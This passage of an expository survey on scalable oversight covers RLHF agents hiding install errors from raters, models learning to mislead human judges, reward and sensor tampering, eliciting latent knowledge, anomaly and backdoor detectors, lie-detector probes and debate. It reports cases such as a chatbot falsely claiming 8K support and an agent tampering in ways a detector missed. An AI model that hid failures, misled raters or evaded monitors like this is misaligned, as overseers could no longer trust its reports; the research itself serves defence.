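A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it increases both the rater's overestimation and the return the rater believes it achieved. It shows overjustification if it reduces the rater's underestimation but also reduces the true return. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

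The paper's main theorem follows from the equation. Suppose training selects a policy with a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return. Then overestimation must be higher than it is for the best policy, or underestimation must be lower. The selected policy must therefore show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In one worked example, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns a reward of 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install a package called CUDA, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 1 more, because the rater dislikes it. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion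 is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return (CUDA succeeds 50% of the time) | Believed return (suspicion 50%) | True return (CUDA succeeds 10% of the time) | Believed return (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

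In the 50% case, a logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and a hidden failure has a return of −5. But a rater who sees a silent log considers a hidden failure (−5) and an agent that stopped (1) equally likely, so they value the run at −2. Hiding the failure therefore lowers the true return by 1 but raises the rater's estimate by 2. Successful installations return 11 either way, so the average believed return is 4.5 for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation.

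A more suspicious rater would solve this case. When the rater's suspicion is above 5/6, the silent log looks worse than an honest failure, so training selects honest logging. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents across a range of settings, and the learned behavior switched where the formula predicted.

Suspicion does not help when CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, but a highly suspicious rater takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore produces overjustification by selecting the logged installation, which usually fails but shows that nothing is hidden. If the rater is trusting, training selects the hidden installation instead. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because stopping always produces the ambiguous silent log, while an attempted installation sometimes produces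 a visible success.

The gap between believed and true return would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. In the pump example, the rater would need to know *f* for the current version of the robot. Training keeps changing the robot, so an estimate of *f* from last month may be wrong.

### Experiments on misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training that looks ordinary makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. One language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general preferences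 between chatbot answers. For the programming task, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest automatic tests, because this resembled how the study's raters checked code.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

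| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Raters' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that raters approve corresponds to *f*, and it rose, so approvals became weaker evidence. Even if the raters had approved every correct program, an approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 3.4 before training (1 ÷ 0.296) and 2.1 after it.

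The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

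They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the feedback-trained model. One failed detector does not show that a model has no deceptive plan, but it is a warning against relying on tools tested only on planted deception.

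A later re-examination considerably weakens the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training set-up was unrealistic. The software cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward models never received the passages. This gave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

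Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three settings, reading with general preferences. They used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the original paper does not mention it.

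The reading results are therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF. They are still useful evidence about training against a judge who cannot see the relevant facts, such as an overseer who has only the robot's video. The critique weakens the programming result less, because much of the problem there was a reward based on two easy tests. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings, which they distinguish from those of hired annotators.

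*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the effect when the hidden facts were product details. A shopping chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customer and rated the service at the end of the conversation. As the chatbot was trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the customers' purchases fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained chatbot falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the televisions on offer had 8K resolution. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. The simulated raters and small models limit how far these results apply to current systems. However, the objection to the reading experiment does not apply here, because the chatbot had all the information it needed to be honest.

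### Rating later, or seeing more

Liang and colleagues reduced the problem by delaying the rating. The rater judged the service only after the simulated customer had chosen a product and a language model had simulated the outcome, such as whether the television met the customer's needs. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and true value, and the approach also did better in a study with human participants. It can still work if the simulated outcome is somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's statements do not influence that outcome. An overseer could similarly wait to rate the pump repair until the pump had run under pressure for a day, but the delay would help little if the robot also supplied the pressure readings.

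Another approach is to account for what the rater could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, using exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, and got the best policy in three. It failed in the 50% installation case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so developers cannot infer from the rater's choices how much the rater values one over the other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the simpler step of training the reward model only on the record the rater sees, for cases where the reward model understands nothing in that record better than the rater does. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may read the full run, including the hidden error, and learn to score such runs highly because the rater never saw the error.

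In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a second AI system that reads everything the agent did. This monitor earns a reward for exposing deception and loses reward for false accusations or missed cases. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent receives a penalty for each confirmed claim. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving and the verifier's errors are small enough. With models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. Both the proof and the method require the monitor to have a complete and accurate record, which it lacks if the agent can alter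 its own logs.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of outside feedback to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Training then uses the supervisor's approval to make the query more or less likely, but not to judge the action the agent carried out.

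Suppose a robot chooses equally often between repairing the pump, which deserves a score of 1, and interfering with the scoring system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score given. In ordinary training, repairing gets 1 and interfering gets 10, so training favours interfering. With decoupled approval, the robot interferes half the time regardless of which action the query is about, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Queries about repairing then get 6 on average and queries about interfering get 5, so training favours repairing. More generally, any amount that tampering adds equally to all queries cancels out of the average update.

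Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. The better of two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent that received its true reward directly also tampered in 6% and earned 14.8. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, so judging each action separately accounted for much of the reduction in tampering and decoupling for the rest.

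They also trained an agent with a penalty from a tampering detector. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Like the robot hand, it needed no plan to evade anyone, because training reinforced whichever ways of tampering the detector missed.

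Decoupled approval requires the supervisor to judge accurately how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, often without seeing anyone carry it out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards supplied these judgements. People would find this harder, and Uesato and colleagues mention that debate or the agent itself might help.

The tampering must also raise or lower the scores for all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method can tolerate some exceptions. The method fails when an action raises only its own score. For example, a robot's videos might convince the overseer that wiping a pump dry is a good way to repair it, which raises the score for that action alone. The overseer will then keep approving the action, even when asked about it while the robot is doing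 something else.

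## Getting a model to report what the cameras miss

An overseer who keeps approving pumps that the robot has only wiped dry doesn't know that the seals are still cracked. No camera shows this, but the robot's software may contain the information, since the software might need it to predict that wiping will make the video look right. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. "Knowledge" here means information present in the model's internal calculations, whether or not the model is aware of it.

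### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

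Any plan that ends with a diamond on camera does well in this search. The plan might lock the robber out, or it might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or hold a picture in front of the lens. In the last two cases, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, because the tampering produces the footage. If an overseer could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get an answer drawn from those calculations, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

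### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, to answer such questions. They would train it on situations where people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly when people are unsure. Training reduces the reporter's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the human labels.

Two different kinds of reporter could achieve a low loss. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for instance, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

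| What happens | Human label: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber holds up a photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so their losses are the same. If developers leave out cases like the fourth because nobody can label them reliably, no training example distinguishes them. If developers include such cases with the wrong label, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

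Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the loss prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would always produce it. They want a method that works in the worst case, since one that relies on people outsmarting the AI could fail soon after the AI overtakes them. They therefore reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, though a method they reject can still work on today's systems.

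### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

One proposal takes labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, and a viewer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this viewer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

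The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It does as well as the direct translator in training, but if the AI later finds an attack that depends on physics nobody knows, the reporter will still answer that the diamond is safe. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that assistants able to explain everything in the predictor might take far more computing power to train than the predictor.

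In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one that looks for answers that change too abruptly. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a picture of it. The screen goes up faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. The camera catches the screen moving in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives the same answer for both, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

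This works only if the predictor represents similar events with similar internal states. It might instead store something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then also change abruptly, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

Developers could also keep a sensor out of training. For example, they might hide a scale under the pedestal, on its own circuit, and use it only to check whether the AI really protects the diamond. Training would not reward the AI for fooling the scale, so the scale would expose a plan that fools the camera with a picture.

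The hidden scale becomes less useful the more often developers consult it. If they keep adjusting the system until the scale gives good readings, they select for systems that produce good readings, even though the readings never enter the training data. The predictor might also learn about the scale from other data, such as building plans. If the system has learned to aim for whatever a person who sees every known sensor's readings would believe, its plans will then make the scale give false readings too. A hidden sensor is a good way to test other methods of getting honest answers, but it is not itself such a method.

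### Good pictures for the wrong reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next looked for a sign of tampering that does not depend on human answers. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts with cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. In these cases, the predicted images agree from frame to frame because a stable object keeps reflecting light into the cameras. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the images still agree, but now because someone designed the fake to match.

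Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model produced an output through its usual internal process. The overseer would only need to know that the process was unusual, not understand it. But harmless events can also be unusual. If a robot repairs a pump properly with a new kind of tool, the video also looks good for a new reason, and a detector that flagged every such repair would often send out technicians unnecessarily.

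A deeper problem is that there may not always be an efficient way to tell two processes apart. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes the test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number *a*, dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Primes pass for every *a*, and most composite numbers fail within a few tries. But rare composites called Carmichael numbers also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

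The reason lies in Fermat's little theorem. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the factors 3, 11 and 17, the exponents *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ is a power of *a*², *a*¹⁰ and *a*¹⁶, and it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, 11 and 17. Multiplying by *a* shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder for each factor. (If a factor divides *a*, both remainders are 0.) The difference *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561, which means 561 passes.

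A prime and 561 both pass the test, but for different reasons. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, so *p* − 1 and *n* − 1 are the same number, while 561 passes because of a coincidence involving its three prime factors.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good footage, a prime to a safe diamond and a Carmichael number to tampering. A random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But a search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes and common among composites may well return a Carmichael number. Likewise, a system that searches for actions that produce good footage may tamper if protecting the diamond is hard and tampering is easy.

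Better primality tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which also checks intermediate steps. If *n* is prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 must itself leave a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. For 561 with *a* = 2, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, but its square leaves a remainder of 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1), so 561 is composite. Someone who has only the Fermat test has no obvious way to derive the better one, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. Training might similarly find a predictor that forecasts tampered footage correctly without finding any way to recognise the tampering.

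At the end of 2022, Christiano knew of no clearly distinct pair of mechanisms that every known efficient test failed to tell apart. He considered this weak evidence for a claim as broad as "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", and put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of it is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists, a better loss function cannot teach the reporter to recognise tampering, and inspecting the network will not reveal it either. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors that are harder to fool.

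It is debatable whether such a predictor "knows" about the tampering at all, but its plans would do just as much harm. *Is ELK enough?* raises the related worry that, for some plausible predictors, even a direct translator would answer "yes" no matter where the diamond was, although the plan contained all the information needed to locate it.

The theory has not advanced much since. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that was online by mid-2026, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside to study why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director writes that the main focus for the next six months will be finding mechanistic explanations of networks and using them to detect misalignment.

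### From toy vaults to planted triggers

Experiments have gone further than the theory, though on easier problems. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called a vault. A robber and a protector then run code, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, an equally hard rock has replaced the diamond, and altered code reports a diamond's shine and description. All three measurements look good, which makes this a fake positive.

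The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, all simple enough that the measurements matched the truth. Another 20,000 were untrusted. Of these, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives, and the detectors had no labels to tell them apart. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%. They built three more datasets in the same way, from text-editing puzzles, stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, and programs that may pass their tests despite being wrong.

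One of the better methods looked for signs of failed tampering, such as the conflicting pictures left by a robber who fools only one of two cameras. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise conflicting measurements, hoping it would also respond to successful tampering, where all the measurements agree. This method did best on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the text puzzles, but on both it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. No method beat the simplest baselines on the code dataset. Four methods beat them on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about whether any came close to the probe trained on the true answers.

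Those models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the datasets were fixed, so nothing in the experiment pressured a model to evade detection. The work is now mainly useful for how it framed the problem.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on models that answered correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and followed a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. The detectors learned normal behaviour from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the faulty behaviour on hard questions. The best detector, which could also use unlabelled test questions, ranked a faulty case as more suspicious than a normal one 94% of the time on average for Mistral 7B, but only 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, many detectors performed close to chance.

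An earlier version of these tests used only the names Alice and Bob, which let a detector succeed by recognizing the name. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks. Johnston and colleagues also found that tasks hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, so running several at once would probably add little.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers one explanation for these mixed results. Current tools for taking a network apart can identify the features active on a given input but not the active mechanisms, because the network's parameters implement those mechanisms.

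In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and measure how closely the resulting changes in its loss on a new input correlate with those on trusted examples. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, a given parameter change tends to affect the loss on both. A weak correlation with every trusted example suggests that the model processed the new input unusually.

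They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method ranked triggered inputs as more suspicious than normal ones 98% of the time, while the best of four detectors based on internal activity did so 76% of the time. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the figures were 100% and 91%.

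These are the best results so far on planted anomalies, but it is uncertain how well they carry over to sensor tampering. The method's theory assumes that a backdoor sits in parts of the network that hardly affect normal behaviour, but a predictor that forecasts tampered footage may use the same knowledge of light, cameras and robbers that it uses for everything else. Discouragingly, the detector that Wen and colleagues tried worked on planted flaws but not on their feedback-trained model.

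### Lie detectors during training

Another line of work uses a model's internal activity to decide which of its answers to review more closely. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in June 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested such a method on models with up to 405 billion parameters. During labelling of the training data, a probe scores each response for signs of deception. Suspicious responses go to an expensive reviewer who reliably prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one who can be fooled. RLHF then proceeds as usual with these labels.

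With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar trend. Larger models seem to separate honest and deceptive responses more cleanly in their internal activity, which makes lies easier to detect. Still, 14% is far more than the 1% that the detector missed before training. Training may have favoured the kinds of lies that the detector missed, or the trained model's responses may have become too different from those used to train the detector.

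The detector works well only on data like its own training data. Set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained and tested on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. For every 10,000 honest responses from Qwen, the expensive reviewer would have to read at least 4,300 instead of 190. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting all flagged responses without review. This worked about as well when false alarms were rare.

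In all these tests, the conversation contained enough information to identify the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would outperform the probe. The SmartVault is harder because evidence of the theft does not appear in anything the overseer can see. The results give some reason to hope that such detectors will keep up as models grow, but they do not show whether a probe can detect a lie that nobody could identify from the text.

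### Where the trusted labels come from

All of these methods need some cases in which people already know the truth, but they need different things from them.

| Method | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Correct answers about situations that people fully understand |
| Tampering detectors of Roger and colleagues | Cases in which every measurement matches the truth; no labelled tampering |
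| Anomaly detectors of Johnston and colleagues | Easy cases that the model answers correctly; no labelled faults |
| Parameter method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues | A small set of inputs that the model handles by its normal mechanism |
| Lie detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues | Responses labelled truthful or deceptive, similar to the training data; also a trusted reviewer, unless developers reject flagged responses |

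*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of the available labels. It trains a model under overseers of varying quality, tells the model how good each one is, and in deployment asks for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal overseer. The model might then draw on everything it has learned about the world. But it might also behave as if the ideal overseer were a very careful person watching the same footage, and the human simulator problem would return.

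For the pump, trusted labels would come from technicians who open the housing and look at the seal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues require trust in the mechanism as well as the outcome, and this inspection does not fully meet that requirement. A robot could fit a sound seal and also tamper with the pressure gauge, and a technician who checked only the seal would add that case to the trusted set. In their experiments, detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor. To check that tampering is below that level in a large archive of repairs, an operator would need to inspect the seals and gauges of about 60 repairs chosen at random and find no tampering. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean inspections would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Retraining may change how the robot works, and the operator would then need new inspections.

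## What debate and other scalable oversight methods assume about observation

Inspecting 60 repairs can show that tampering is rare, but not whether tonight's repair is sound. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help with individual cases by making each judgement left to a person small enough to get right. Some of these judgements are about reasoning, such as whether one step follows from another, but others are about the world, such as whether a valve is closed, and require an observation. The main papers on four well-known methods differ a good deal in what they say about how reliable that observation is.

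### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes winning moves more common. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

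A debater needs to find only one flaw in the other side's case, so the debate follows a single line of argument to a point small enough for the judge to decide. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate now depends on how long an expedited passport takes, which the judge must know, look up or take on trust.

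When a question comes with too much material for a person to read, the debaters reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Otherwise, they write, it would be like debating the result of a coin flip without ever revealing the coin.

Their experiments met this condition by design. In one experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a neural network, could not see. Each program claimed that the image showed a particular digit, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. If it could have invented pixels, it might have drawn part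 of the digit it claimed.

They also played an informal game in which two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob has to keep inventing details until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. One trustworthy pixel is enough to check a long argument because either debater can steer the argument towards it.

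### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to build answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. A person splits a question into sub-questions, passes them to copies of the current model, and combines the copies' answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model helps with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

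Observations enter through "primitive questions", which are sub-questions that ask for a fact and that nobody can split further. In the experiments, which used five mathematical puzzles and a program in place of the person, these questions immediately received the correct answer. In one puzzle, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The primitive question was where a single shuffle sends a given item. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 63 would be error-free only 53% of the time (0.99⁶³).

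The paper leaves open where correct answers would come from for tasks other than puzzles. Its longest example compares two designs for a public transport system and includes a sub-question about current usage, with a note to "correct for measurement issues". That note covers a faulty passenger counter, but not one that someone has rigged to favour one design.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends learned reward models, as in RLHF, to work that the user cannot evaluate alone. The user trains a simple agent, which helps the user evaluate the results of a more capable agent, which in turn helps with the next, and so on. For example, an assistant might review a research agent's paper to check that the agent performed the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately.

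This method relies on observation every time the user or an assistant evaluates an outcome, and the assistant reviewing the paper needs a true record of the experiments. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent might interfere with the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model receives, the reward model's code or the stored reward. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, so they suggest securing the hardware and software around it. In 2018 they considered the known examples somewhat contrived. One was the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could in theory use it to raise the score.

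Debate and other scalable oversight methods also leave open whether mistakes grow as each agent helps train the next. For example, if an assistant trusts a falsified pressure gauge, the agent it helps train will learn that falsifying the gauge is rewarded.

### Process supervision

Process supervision means giving feedback on each step of a piece of work, as well as or instead of on its result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the steps of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on about 800,000 of these labels learned to predict them. For each new problem, it then chose the one it rated highest from many solutions. Its choice was correct for 78% of the test problems, clearly more than for a reward model trained only on final answers.

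In "Let's Verify Step by Step", the labellers could check solutions to mathematics problems without observing the world, because a step in algebra contains everything a person needs to check it. They also had the correct final answers. Lightman and colleagues say nobody knows how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

Steps include observations when they involve tools such as a web search. In *ToolComp* (2025), human annotators marked the model's thought, its choice of action and its input to the tool as correct or incorrect at each step, but they did not grade what the tool returned. Unlike most people overseeing a distant robot, the annotators could use the same tools as the model.

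*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues that process supervision removes an incentive to tamper. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for later changing users' preferences. Decoupled approval, from the apple-collecting experiment, is a particularly pure version of this idea.

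The argument holds for tampering with later feedback, but the reviewer still depends on what they see while judging the current step. If a robot writes "the gauge reads zero, so I will open the housing", a reviewer will rightly approve the reasoning, but the room will flood if the gauge is wrong.

| Method | Where an observation enters | What the main paper says about its reliability |
|---|---|---|
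| Debate | A debater reveals part of the material | It cannot be a lie; the experiments ensured this |
| Iterated amplification | A sub-question asks for a fact | Mostly unstated; the experiments supplied correct answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user or an assistant evaluates an outcome | Agents may tamper with it; hardware and software may need strengthening |
| Process supervision | A step relies on a reading or a tool's output | The question does not arise in mathematics; wider use is untested |

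### One frame of a closed valve

Suppose the robot has to open a pump housing, which is safe only if a valve upstream is closed. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, have access to the station's systems. Bob says the valve is closed, and Alice correctly says it is open. They agree about which valve matters and that its handle lies across the pipe when closed, so the argument narrows to one camera frame that shows the handle in that position. Alice says the frame is synthetic, and the judge has no way to authenticate it.

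Alice can still win if the valve has left other traces. Water flowing through an open valve fills a tank downstream, and the water company reads the tank's level with its own meter. Suppose the judge ignores the frame and starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the valve is closed. Suppose the meter shows a rising level 98% of the time when the valve is open and 2% when it is closed. A rising level then changes the odds to 4 to 49, or a 7.5% chance that the valve is closed. Bob now has to explain the water, just as the liar in the photograph game had to explain the missing grass. This works only if Bob could not have altered the meter as well.

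Without a second trace, Alice might show that tampering was possible by pointing out that the robot's software had permission to overwrite the camera's files and that nobody else kept a copy. That may be enough, depending on the judge's rule, even though it doesn't show that the valve is open. If the robot may open the housing only when someone has established that the valve is closed, the judge should refuse and send a technician. If the judge must accept the frame until someone disproves it, Alice loses. In the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano favours the cautious rule, suggesting that debates need only settle, under a very conservative standard, whether a set of recorded observations could be the result of tampering.

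The cautious rule can also reward a dishonest debater. On a night when the valve really is closed and Bob's frame is genuine, a dishonest Alice can still object, truthfully, that the robot could have overwritten the file. If this is always true, she always wins and the technician always has to go. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who justifiably says that a question has no clear answer, but they note that debate becomes useless if this argument works every time. The rule is useful only if some records are good enough to defeat the objection.

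In some cases Alice cannot win on the evidence even when she is honest. Suppose every reading from the station passes through one controller that Bob could have altered, and nobody can visit. On one night the valve is open and Bob has forged the frame. On another the valve is closed and Alice falsely claims that the frame is forged. If the debaters can say and show exactly the same things on both nights, the judge must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong on one. This is the same problem as the coin that nobody reveals, and it resembles the mirror worlds in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Cleverer debaters and longer debates make no difference. The judge's best option is to choose whichever answer was more likely before the debate.

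Debate also offers no protection if somebody else forged the frame and both debaters believe it, because they will agree that the valve is closed.

### The judge as an oracle

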